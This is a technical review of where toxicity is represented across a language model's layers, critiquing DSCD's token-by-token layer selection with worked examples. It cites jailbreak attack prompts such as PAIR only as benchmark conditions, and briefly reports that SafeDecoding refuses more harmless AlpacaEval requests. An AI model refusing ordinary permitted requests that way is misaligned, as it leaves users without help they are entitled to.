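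A common word such as "the" can appear to settle early because the model's default prediction happens to be correct. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in the language made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third at the last layer. The model has little context at the first layer, so the lens shows a prediction based on word frequency, and later layers overturn most of these predictions. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each word entered the top ranks, which should exclude some predictions that were correct by chance, and the order of the parts of speech was similar.

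Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens itself created the preference for common words by training one in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" still dominated the early predictions. With the plain readout, rare words dominate the early layers instead, which they attribute to the readout's failure to decode those layers.

Depth also varies within a single name. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City" as the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is easy to predict. These averages cover only answers the model got right. When Gupta and colleagues examined wrong answers, the first token no longer settled later than single-token answers did, but later tokens still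 mostly settled at earlier layers than the first.

### Resolution depth

These comparisons mix the type of word with how predictable it is, since function words are usually easier to guess. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, separate the two. They start from surprisal, s = −log p, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. They read the surprisal of the word that actually comes next at every layer, and define its resolution depth as

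D(w) = Σ v_i |s_i − s_{i−1}| / Σ |s_i − s_{i−1}|, with v_i = (i − ½)/L

Here s_i is the surprisal after layer i, L is the number of layers, and v_i is the midpoint of the step from layer i−1 to layer i, on a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more.

Take two words in a hypothetical four-layer model:

| | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 | D |
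|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Word B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.78 |

The midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Word A's surprisal changes by 6, 1, 1 and 0, so

D = (0.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 1 + 0.875 × 0) / 8 = 1.75 / 8 ≈ 0.22

Both words end with a surprisal of 2, or a probability of about 14%, but the model settles on A near the first layer and B near the last. Since D is an average, it can fall at a layer where surprisal does not change. A word whose surprisal changed by 4 at the first layer and by 4 at the last would have a D of 0.5, although nothing changed in between.

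Riccio and Maturo applied this measure to ten models and 81,957 words from eight collections of English reading data. Among words with similar final surprisal, those that resolved late were slightly more often function words, with a median share of 55% compared with 50% among those that resolved early. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite order, but the two results are compatible. Function words can settle early overall because they are predictable, and lose that advantage when compared with equally predictable content words. "The" was common among both the earliest and the latest words, so the context matters as well as the word.

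Some evidence suggests that resolution depth is more than an artefact of the lens. People took longer to read late-resolving words than equally surprising early-resolving ones, and resolution depth no longer predicted this difference when the order of the layers was scrambled. However, the effect was small and uneven. Adding resolution depth improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the average improvement across the eight collections was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

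The exact layer numbers in both studies may be inaccurate, because both used publicly released tuned lenses. Riccio and Maturo note that a later version of the tuned-lens paper describes these lenses as severely undertrained. Better lenses could move the average for determiners away from layer 5.

### What this implies for toxic words

Insults and slurs are mostly fairly rare nouns and adjectives, so models probably settle on them in late layers, as they do on other content words. If a slur consists of several tokens, the model will probably settle on the first in a later layer than the rest. Predictions within a toxic response should therefore settle at many depths. The same is true of a response about gardening, so this variation alone isn't evidence of anything specific to toxicity.

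The depth at which a model settles on a toxic word can also differ from the depth at which it settles on being toxic. Suppose the text so far is "He is a complete", and the readouts at two layers are as follows:

| | "idiot" | "moron" | "fool" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Last layer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The JSD between the two layers is about 0.08, and "idiot" becomes clearly the most likely word only after layer 12, but the probability of an insult is 0.60 at both layers. A measure of when the word settles would therefore give a late layer, even though an insult was already likely at layer 12. In this example, every insult in the response could become likely at the same layer, even if the exact words settled at different ones.

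To test the token-level claim, researchers would have to measure toxicity itself at each layer, separately for each token. They could add up the probability of all toxic words in a tuned-lens readout, or use a toxicity probe, which would also cover harmful text made of ordinary words. They would need to compare each toxic word with a harmless one that has the same part of speech and similar frequency, surprisal and number of tokens, because these could affect depth. Dong and colleagues' premise would have direct support if the layer where toxicity emerges differed between tokens of the same response by more than the measurement error.

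## How does token-by-token layer selection work in detoxification, and what did it achieve?

Dong and colleagues presented Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding (DSCD) in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Like DoLa, DSCD changes the probability of each next token during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it targets toxic text instead of false statements.

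### Four layers and one formula

DSCD combines the early-exit readouts of four layers.

| Layer | How DSCD chooses it | How often it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| T, the toxic layer | Largest distance between a safe and an unsafe response (DINM's rule) | Once per response, or once per model |
| S, the safety layer | Readout with the largest JSD from T's readout | For every token |
| E, the output layer | Always the last layer | Never changes |
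| H, the hallucination layer | Readout with the largest JSD from E's prediction | For every token |

H is the counterpart of the early layer M in DoLa. At each step, DSCD first builds a distribution that is meant to favour the words the model should avoid:

q_B(x) = q_H(x) − q_S(x) + q_T(x)

It then scores each candidate word by how much more probable the last layer makes it than q_B does:

score(x) = log( q_E(x) / q_B(x) )

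A softmax turns these scores into the new probabilities. Dong and colleagues reason that subtracting S from T leaves the toxic part, because T's readout favours toxic words and S's does not. They add H to suppress false content as well.

DSCD also keeps DoLa's plausibility cut-off, a tenth of the top word's final probability.

Suppose the text so far is "He is a complete", and only three words can follow:

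| | "idiot" | "stranger" | "mystery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| q_T | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| q_S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| q_H | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| q_E / q_B | 0.71 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| New probability | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The cut-off is 0.05, so all three words pass it. Taking the softmax of the log ratios divides each ratio by their sum, which is 3.71 here. The probability of "idiot" falls from 50% to about 19%, and "stranger" becomes the most likely word.

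The cut-off limits what DSCD can do when the model is confident. If the last layer gave "idiot" a probability of 0.95, no other word could reach the threshold of 0.095. "Idiot" would be the only candidate left, so DSCD would output it regardless of the other three layers.

The example also shows how S and H can cancel out. S's readout is further from E's than H's is (a JSD of 0.081 against 0.064), so if these were the model's only layers, DSCD's rule would choose S as the hallucination layer too. Then q_H would equal q_S, q_B would equal q_T, and "idiot" would fall only to 26%. This could happen fairly often, because T is usually close to the last layer, and a readout far from T's is likely to be far from the last layer's too. Dong and colleagues report that the hallucination layer can coincide with the safety layer in all three models whose layers they describe.

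### What happens when the combination is negative?

The value q_B can be negative, so it is not always a valid probability. Suppose S instead gives the three words 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the rest of the example stays the same. For "stranger", q_B is then 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the logarithm of 0.4 / −0.1 is undefined.

This happens whenever S gives a word more probability than H and T together, so it affects the words that the supposed safety layer favours most. If a program replaces the negative value with a small positive one, such as 0.001, "stranger" gets a ratio of 400 and nearly all the probability. If it drops the word instead, "idiot" rises from 50% to 65%.

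Dong and colleagues give no rule for negative values, but their experiments suggest that the program does not use the formula as written. One variant replaces q_B with q_H − q_S. These two distributions each sum to one, so their difference sums to zero and is negative for some words unless they are identical. Another variant uses q_S − q_H − q_T, which sums to −1. Neither variant could give every word a usable score without some correction.

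The likeliest explanation is that the program combines logits, the raw scores that a model computes before the softmax. When they discuss the first variant, Dong and colleagues do write of subtracting the "logits distribution" of the safety layer, although they use the word loosely elsewhere. Adding and subtracting logits amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities:

q_B(x) ∝ q_H(x) · q_T(x) / q_S(x)

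This version is always positive. In the original example, it lowers "idiot" to about 17%, close to the 19% from the published formula. With the altered S, where the published formula fails, it lowers "idiot" to about 7%.

### Which layers change from token to token?

T is the only one of the four layers that DSCD treats as the location of toxic content, and it stays the same throughout a response, despite the objection to sequence-level localisation. Dong and colleagues chart the layers chosen for one input on each model and report that the toxic layer is constant within a sequence, while S and H vary. They call T a coarse, sequence-level location from which they derive the token-level ones.

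The chart therefore shows only that the layer whose readout differs most from T's changes between tokens, as does the layer whose readout differs most from E's. It does not establish the broader claim that toxic information appears at different depths for different tokens. S and H would probably vary in harmless text too, since the depth at which predictions settle depends on the word.

T also varies little between responses. It was mostly layer 28 of 32 in Llama2-7b-chat, layer 31 of 32 in Mistral-7b-v0.1 and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-7b-instruct. In the last two models, this is the layer just before the output. Dong and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may accumulate more toxicity, but DINM's rule tends to select late layers for any two different texts.

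DINM deliberately uses a single location. Wang and colleagues argue that the harm in an answer comes from the meaning of the whole context, so earlier editing methods, which target particular words or phrases, do not suit the task. They call for finer localisation in future work, down to individual neurons within a layer. Their argument holds for harmful instructions made of ordinary words, but a token-level location makes more sense for an insult, where one word causes most of the offence.

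### The two modes and their safety scores

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD in two modes. MODE-1 finds T separately for each prompt, which requires both a safe and an unsafe response to that prompt. A benchmark can supply this pair, but a chatbot would have to generate it for each new request. MODE-2 instead uses as T the layer that MODE-1 selected most often for that model. It also restricts the search for S and H to a few layers (0, 2, 15, 28 and 31 in the Llama and Mistral models).

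The main test was SafeEdit, the benchmark built for DINM. Each figure below is the average of five safety rates, one for harmful questions asked directly and four for harmful questions inside attack prompts. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, labelled the responses as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Unmodified | MODE-1 | MODE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 57.52% | 65.93% | 62.12% |
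| Llama2-7b-chat, uncensored | 36.00% | 50.86% | 49.71% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 43.26% | 51.26% | 48.07% |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 42.07% | 57.93% | 56.30% |

The average gain is 11.78 points in MODE-1 and 9.34 in MODE-2. The five MODE-2 rates printed for Qwen2 actually average 57.78%, which would raise the MODE-2 gain to about 9.7 points. The improvement came from the attack prompts. On undisguised questions, MODE-1 lowered the safety rate from 90% to 88% on Llama2-7b-chat and from 76% to 70% on Qwen2.

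DINM ends every prompt with a sentence asking the model to answer if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues tested that sentence without editing the model. It raised the average of the same five rates from about 44% to 65% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 46% to 72% on Mistral. These gains are larger than DSCD's 8 points on each model, although the starting scores and test runs differ.

DSCD can also run on a model that another method has already changed. Adding it to DINM raised the average on Llama2-7b-chat from 95.20% to 98.81% in MODE-1 and 97.19% in MODE-2. On Mistral, the average rose from 74.84% to 78.47% in MODE-1 and 78.67% in MODE-2. The gain on Mistral came entirely from unfamiliar attack prompts. In MODE-2, the safety rate for a known question with a new attack prompt rose from 53% to 69%, while the rate for a new question with the known attack prompt fell from 89% to 81%.

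However, this DINM baseline on Mistral is much weaker than the original. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 96.55% for DINM alone on the same model and the same five kinds of input. DINM with DSCD is therefore about 18 points below the original result for DINM alone. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the rerun scored higher than the original, at 95.20% compared with 88.59%. Small differences between DINM and DINM with DSCD are hard to interpret when two runs of DINM can differ by more than 20 points.

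Dong and colleagues also added DSCD to models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer over another. On the uncensored Llama 2, SFT alone reached 71.80%, well above DSCD alone, and adding DSCD raised this to 75% in MODE-1 and 76% in MODE-2. On Qwen2, SFT alone reached 56.40%, and adding DSCD raised this to 72.80% and 74.00%.

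When DSCD was used alone, MODE-1, which locates the toxic layer T for each response, beat MODE-2, which fixes T for each model, by one to four points. But MODE-2 scored higher in four of the six combinations with DINM, SFT or DPO. This inconsistency is some evidence that locating T for each response isn't important, but MODE-2 also searches fewer layers for S and H, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

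### How much of the gain depends on the judge?

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their RoBERTa classifier can detect only whether certain words from its training data appear, not what the response means, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge some of the responses. This weakness matters especially for DSCD, which makes certain words less likely, because a response could avoid those words and pass the classifier while still being harmful.

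| Model | Gain by RoBERTa, MODE-1 / MODE-2 | Gain by GPT-4o, MODE-1 / MODE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 8.4 / 4.6 points | 2.9 / 1.6 points |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 15.9 / 14.2 points | 4.9 / 5.3 points |

With GPT-4o as the judge, about a third of the gain remains. The results for the uncensored Llama 2 do not clarify this, because they repeat numbers from elsewhere in the same work. The unmodified model has the same scores as Llama2-7b-chat, and all four combinations with SFT and DPO have the same scores under GPT-4o as under RoBERTa.

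The samples also appear to be small and unequal. Every DSCD score for Llama2-7b-chat under GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/49, which suggests that each score is based on 49 responses and that a single response changes it by about two points. The RoBERTa scores for the uncensored Llama 2 fit samples of 35 with DSCD and about 270 without it. A true gain of 2.9 points would be very hard to distinguish from chance in samples of this size.

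On three other sets of harmful questions, DSCD raised the safety rate by an average of between 2 and 7 points with RoBERTa as the judge, and between 1 and 2.5 points with GPT-4o. For Mistral on one of these sets, DangerousQA, DSCD lowered the safety rate by 17 points according to RoBERTa but raised it by 4 according to GPT-4o.

In one test that didn't use judges, Dong and colleagues took the safe and unsafe responses that SafeEdit supplies for each of 1,350 items and checked which one Llama2-7b-chat assigned a higher probability. The unmodified model assigned a higher probability to the safe response for 1,062 items, and with DSCD it did so for 1,077. This gain of about one percentage point is small, but a method could change what a model writes by altering a few decisive words without changing which of two complete responses is more probable.

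DSCD may be more effective against toxic wording than against harmful answers. On a single sentence that prompted the models to complete a swear word, it lowered the average probability of that word by 48.7%. Reversing the combination raised the probability by 11.2%, which suggests that the formula acts in the intended direction in this case. Mistral's most likely continuation was harmless and did not change with DSCD. One sentence is too little to generalise from, but this is the only one of these experiments that directly measures the probability of a toxic word.

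### Fluency, running time and SafeDecoding

Dong and colleagues scored fluency from short word sequences, and the score falls when a text repeats itself. On SafeEdit, DSCD alone reduced fluency in all four models. In MODE-1, fluency fell least on Qwen2, from 7.82 to 7.49, and most on Mistral, from 7.22 to 6.03. DINM reduced it further, to 5.85 on Llama2-7b-chat and 4.57 on Mistral, but was also far more effective at detoxification on this benchmark.

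MODE-2 added about 5% to the running time on Mistral and 16% on Qwen2. On Mistral, it took 80 seconds, compared with 89 for DINM. Two measurements for the uncensored Llama 2 conflict. The unmodified model took about 66 seconds in both, but DSCD took 57 seconds in one and 70 in the other. Time per token would be a better measure, because total time also depends on how much a model writes. Dong and colleagues attribute the speed of their SFT models to shorter answers. They give no times for MODE-1, which must also process a safe and an unsafe response.

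They also compared DSCD with SafeDecoding, which uses a second copy of the model with extra safety training. The hardest test was PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against the unmodified Llama2-7b-chat, 10% against DSCD in MODE-2, and 4% against SafeDecoding. The other attacks had success rates at or near zero even against the unmodified model, so they are of little use for judging either defence.

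SafeDecoding's greater safety seems to have come with more refusals of harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the rate used elsewhere to measure attack success presumably measures how often the model complied. It was 94% for the unmodified model, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding. This is an advantage for DSCD, which also needs no second model.

In the same comparison, the unmodified Llama2-7b-chat has an attack success rate of 0% on SafeEdit. In the main results, RoBERTa classified about half of that model's answers to the attack prompts as unsafe, and GPT-4o classified more than half as unsafe. The two experiments must therefore define a successful attack very differently, so their scores are hardly comparable.

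### Does choosing S and H for each token help?

All of these comparisons test DSCD as a whole, so any of the four things it adds to an unmodified model could be responsible for the gain: the contrast with T, the contrast with S and H, the choice of S and H for each token, and the plausibility cut-off.

Dong and colleagues separate some of these parts in experiments on Llama2-7b-chat, with RoBERTa as the judge. Each variant replaces q_B with a different combination.

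| Combination | Average safety rate |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 57.52% |
| H | 60.00% |
| H + T | 60.82% |
| H − S | 61.63% |
| T | 61.71% |
| H − S + T, MODE-2 | 62.12% |
| H − S + T, MODE-1 | 65.93% |
| S − H − T (the reverse) | 56.48% |

They conclude that token-level detoxification works better than sequence-level detoxification because H − S scored higher than H + T. But both include H, a token-level layer. The more direct comparison is between H − S, which uses only layers chosen for each token, and T, which uses only the layer chosen for the whole response. These are practically tied, with T slightly ahead. Even the 0.8-point difference between H − S and H + T amounts to only about two responses if each of the five scores is based on 49 responses.

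MODE-1 scored about four points above T alone, so S and H may contribute. But MODE-2, which also chooses S and H for each token, scored only 0.4 points above T alone.

None of the variants keeps S and H fixed across tokens. Doing so would test the token-level claim most directly, because it would change only how often DSCD chooses the layers. Suppose S were always layer 2 and H always layer 0. If the safety rate stayed at 65.93%, choosing the layers again for every token would have no benefit. If it fell to 61%, that repeated choice would account for most of the improvement over the unmodified model. The experiment would take little extra work, because *Code for the paper "DoLa"* already has a "static" setting that contrasts one early layer, named by the user, with the last layer at every token.

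Other useful controls are also missing. Choosing S at random would show whether the JSD rule finds better layers than chance. Applying only the plausibility cut-off would show how much of the gain comes from removing unlikely words, which can make a model safer if it normally samples words in proportion to their probability.

### Is the safety layer safe or just unreadable?

DSCD selects layer S because its readout is furthest from T's. That layer may favour harmless words, or the output head may be unable to decode its hidden state.

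In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the early layers that DoLa selects by the same kind of rule. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions and measured the entropy of the readouts, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when it is spread evenly. The average entropy was 1.37 for the full model's predictions and 11.75 for the selected early readouts, just below the maximum of 11.76 for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the full model's top 25 tokens was also in the early readout's top 25. DoLa often chose the earliest layer available.

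Readouts this flat carry almost no information about the next word, toxic or otherwise. They would also make S and H nearly irrelevant in DSCD. Each word would have a probability of around 0.00001 in both, so their difference would be close to zero and q_B would be almost identical to q_T. Combining logits leads to the same result. DSCD would then contrast the last layer with one fixed toxic layer, even if S and H changed from token to token. This would be consistent with the small gap between MODE-2 and T alone.

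The layers DSCD selects make this plausible for two of its models, Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral. In both, Dong and colleagues found S mostly in shallow layers and H mostly at layer 0, the embedding layer. The hidden state there is just the current token's vector, without any context, so it can hardly contain the "hallucinated knowledge" about the answer that their interpretation requires. Qwen2, which had the largest gains, may be different because both S and H were in its deeper layers.

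In *PruneCD*, Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by skipping a few layers and running the rest to the end, instead of stopping the model early. The output head then receives the kind of hidden state it was trained on. When they skipped eight middle layers, the average entropy was 2.27, and 15.5 of the top 25 words matched the full model's. They choose the layers in advance, by testing which ones hurt accuracy most when removed, and skip the same ones for every token. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on school maths from 77.2% to 81.4%, while DoLa, which chooses a layer for each token, reached 78.2%. A fixed set of layers can therefore do better than a layer chosen for each token if its predictions are more informative.

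Researchers can also keep the early exit but choose the layer by a different signal. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) uses the attention weights on earlier tokens, which sum to one and so form a probability distribution over the text so far. This distribution does not pass through the output head, which avoids the problem of unreadable layers at the selection stage.

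They tested three rules. One selects the layer whose attention has the largest JSD from the last layer's attention. The other two use the entropy of the attention weights a(i):

entropy = −Σ a(i) ln a(i)

Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on three earlier tokens have an entropy of 0.39, while weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09. One rule selects the layer with the lowest entropy, where the model concentrates on a few tokens, and the other selects the layer with the highest. The method then contrasts the selected layer's readout with the final prediction, as DoLa does.

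On LLaMA-7B, Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa's own rule rarely varied its choice of layer. When choosing from the upper half of the model on TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16, the lowest allowed, more than 80% of the time. The rule based on attention JSD did the same. The lowest-entropy rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30 and scored 62.8, compared with DoLa's 56.5, on a measure that credits all correct answers. It was slightly worse at picking the single best answer, at 33.4% compared with DoLa's 34.6%.

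This is some evidence that varying the layer can help, but the lowest-entropy rule also selected deeper layers, so a fixed layer around 26 might have done as well. Sakai and colleagues do not report that comparison.

On Mistral-7B, the choice of rule made almost no difference. The unmodified model picked the single best answer 30.8% of the time, DoLa 35.1%, and each of the three attention rules 35.0%. The rules that select the highest and the lowest entropy are opposites, so at least one of them should have scored lower if each token had its own right layer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with all four methods between 35.5% and 35.6%. These experiments measure factual accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and toxicity could behave differently. But Dong and colleagues also tested DSCD on Mistral-7B, and in that model, at least for factuality, most of the benefit of contrasting layers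 does not depend on which layer the method selects for each token.

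## Is toxicity itself represented at different depths?

DSCD chooses layers for each token by comparing predictions, without measuring whether the hidden states are toxic. Dong and colleagues' claim that toxic regions shift from token to token therefore needs support from studies that measure toxicity directly. Several research groups have tracked toxicity or harmfulness across a model's layers, but most average over a text's tokens before comparing layers. These averages can show differences between layers or between kinds of harm, but not between tokens within one response.

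### Toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, searched each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium for a toxic direction, meaning the direction in which a layer's output shifts when a text is toxic. They gave the model 500 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not, and averaged the output of each layer's MLP over each sentence. Subtracting the non-toxic average from the toxic one left one difference vector per pair. They removed the part that mostly reflects very common words, stacked the remaining differences for layer ℓ as the rows of a matrix T_ℓ, and looked for the direction that accounts for most of them:

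d_ℓ = the vector d of length 1 for which ‖T_ℓ d‖ is largest

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique, finds this direction. To interpret it, Duan and colleagues multiplied it by the weights of the output head, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and listed the words with the highest scores. This works like an early-exit readout, but is applied to a direction instead of a hidden state.

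| Layer | Words with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "Painter", "proper", "squared" |
| 4 | Sexual and vulgar words, and "kittens" |
| 12 | Swear words, mixed with "bag" and "dragon" |
| 14 | Swear words |
| 24 | Single letters, punctuation, "the", "and" |

Duan and colleagues conclude that toxic and non-toxic texts differ mainly in context words in early layers, toxic words in middle layers, and symbols and common words in final layers. They also scored directions by how many of each one's top words appear on a list of offensive words. The five highest-scoring directions came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and all pointed almost the same way.

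*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds Qwen3-0.6B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27. The top words were toxic at layers 7, 21 and 22, but not at layers 0, 12 and 27. The list for layer 12, near the middle of the model, includes "ratified" and fragments such as "municip" and "internation". The results for this model therefore do not fit a simple division into early, middle and late layers.

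This gap could come from the method. If d makes ‖T_ℓ d‖ as large as possible, so does −d, and SVD can return either one. One end of a toxic direction may correspond to swear words and the other to formal vocabulary, and "ratified" at layer 12 or "Conference" and "Historic" at layer 27 would fit the formal end. Unless the researchers fixed the sign before listing the words, a layer could look free of toxicity because the list shows the formal end of its direction.

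The output head reads lower layers poorly, which may also cause errors. A direction at layer 1 could separate toxic from non-toxic text perfectly and still produce a list of unrelated words when read through the output head. The readouts are therefore good evidence that layers 14 to 21 of GPT-2 Medium promote toxic words, but poor evidence that toxicity is absent from layers 1 and 2.

### Are the toxic directions shared between layers?

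Both versions of the work argue that toxic directions are global, with the same few directions applying throughout the model, and use this to justify removing them from many layers at once. One test added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer to the average activation for harmless Wikipedia sentences at an early or late layer, then used the output head's weights to find the top words. These changed from harmless to toxic at both depths.

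However, this result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic:

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100 · Ed

Suppose an ordinary word scores 8 on x and 0 on d, while a swear word scores 2 on x and 0.5 on d. After the addition, the ordinary word still scores 8 and the swear word scores 52. The list turns toxic wherever x comes from, because the added term outweighs x. To show that an early layer shares the direction, the researchers would need to add the direction at that layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model's output becomes more toxic.

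The similarity between directions from different layers is better evidence. It is close to 1, the maximum, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 Medium and between layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B. Directions from other pairs of layers are less similar, even when both have toxic top words, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign that a model has several toxic directions. The evidence supports the view that some layers share a toxic direction, and these layers tend to be close together.

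### Why ProFS seemed to find the opposite

Duan and colleagues adapted their method from ProFS, which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) developed in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* to remove toxic directions from a model's weights. The ProFS paper's appendix has a passage headed "Toxicity is Similarly Encoded Across Layers", which seems to contradict Duan and colleagues' findings.

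Both teams studied GPT-2 Medium, so the model cannot explain the difference. Their methods are also nearly the same, but they cover different ranges of layers. Uppaal and colleagues base the statement on layers 14 and 16, both in the region where Duan and colleagues also found toxic words. The two studies agree on those layers, and the heading is too broad.

The toxic directions differ even between layers 14 and 16. At layer 14, the two strongest directions have toxic top words, while the third and fourth concern general topics such as politics. At layer 16, the three strongest directions are toxic, and the third is about sexual violence and body parts. The representation of toxicity can gain or lose a component within two layers, although the strongest direction stays much the same.

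Uppaal and colleagues also removed the toxic directions from different ranges of layers, using each layer's own directions. They measured how toxic the model's continuations were for prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
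| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Editing layers 1–10 made the model much more toxic, though it should have reduced toxicity if every layer encoded it in a similar way. The strongest directions in those layers may not encode toxicity, in which case removing them only damaged the model. Alternatively, the model may use toxic directions in those layers to recognise toxic text and avoid continuing it. Removing random directions from the same layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

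No single layer in the upper half accounts for toxicity either. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 11 to 24 one at a time, the changes in word probabilities added up to roughly the change from editing those layers together. Every layer contributed, and the later ones had larger effects. In this model, at least, toxic output seems to build up over many layers, so a method that selects one of them would miss most of the effect.

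### Aligned probing: toxicity is easiest to read in the lower layers

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2026) used probes instead of word lists. It tested more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families on about 22,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models continue text in a toxic way. Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, rated the openings and continuations for general toxicity, profanity, insults, sexually explicit language, identity attacks and threats.

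For each layer, Waldis and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the opening and, separately, over all those of the continuation. They trained linear probes to predict the toxicity scores from these averages, and evaluated the probes by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions.

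| Hidden states averaged over | Toxicity the probe predicts | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Opening | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Opening | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Opening | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined gradually. Waldis and colleagues contrast this early peak with earlier work that projected hidden states onto words and located toxicity in upper layers. They suggest that lower layers compute rich information about the text, and that upper layers lose some of it when converting it into a choice of words. Control tasks like those described earlier supported the probe results.

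These findings are compatible with the word lists from GPT-2. A probe is fitted to each layer's own format, so it can detect toxicity at layers that the output head cannot decode. A high score in the first few layers may also require very little understanding of the text. The hidden state of a swear word there is still close to the word's embedding, so a probe on the averaged hidden states can do well by detecting which words the text contains.

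Averaging over tokens removes the comparison that Dong and colleagues' claim requires, but Waldis and colleagues compare two groups of tokens. Information about the opening's toxicity increased later in the states of the continuation than in those of the opening, and its correlation took six layers to exceed 0.60. This makes sense, because attention has to carry the information from the opening's tokens to the new ones. It is direct evidence that the same information can become readable at different depths in different parts of a text. However, because the result concerns the opening's toxicity, it is little evidence of whether two insults in the same continuation peak at different layers.

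### Differences between kinds of toxicity

The peak depth also varied between kinds of toxicity. Probes detected identity attacks best around layer 7 and sexually explicit language best at lower layers. They detected threats less well than general toxicity at any depth.

Waldis and colleagues relate these differences to how much each kind depends on single words. For a text with toxicity score t(text), they define word sensitivity as

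ζ = (highest score of any single word) − t(text)

Suppose a vulgar joke scores 0.5 for toxicity and its rudest word scores 0.7 alone. The joke's ζ is 0.2, because the word alone is more toxic than the whole joke. A threat might also score 0.5 while its most toxic word, "kill", scores only 0.3. Its ζ is then −0.2, because the threat depends on how the words combine. On average, ζ was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language, and near or below zero for insults, identity attacks and threats.

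A model may need more layers to recognise kinds of toxicity that depend on context, since attention must first combine the relevant words. But the weaker results for threats may be partly due to the data. The average threat score was 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity. If most texts score close to zero, there is little variation to predict, and small errors in the scores lower the correlation more.

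This comparison indirectly supports the token-level claim. If a response contains both a swear word and a veiled threat, different layers may best represent each. Depth would then vary between tokens, but because of the kind of toxicity. This could happen even if all swear words were best represented at one layer and all threats at another.

### Could the layers that represent toxicity reduce it?

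To test whether models use this information, Waldis and colleagues skipped layers 2 to 10 of an OLMo model, one at a time. Skipping a layer raised the toxicity of the most toxic continuation by 2 points on average, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. The increase was largest for layer 7, at 6.2 points. It reached 16 points for profanity but was minor for threats.

Their comparison of models is consistent with this. Models whose continuation states carried more information about the opening's toxicity tended to write less toxic text, with a correlation of −0.89 for toxic openings. Waldis and colleagues conclude that encoding more information about the input's toxicity causes models to produce less toxic output.

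If they are right, the layer that best represents toxicity may be a bad target for removal. Toxicity increased after Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 1–10 of GPT-2 Medium, which would fit this explanation. But skipping a whole layer also damages the model more generally, and that could make its text more toxic. Waldis and colleagues did not skip any layers above 10, so their experiment cannot show whether lower layers matter more than upper ones.

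### Scores for single tokens

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, come closest to measuring how harmfulness changes with depth for individual tokens. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as weapons, data theft and employment scams, at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe to separate ten harmful prompts of one kind from ten ordinary instructions, then applied the probes to single tokens.

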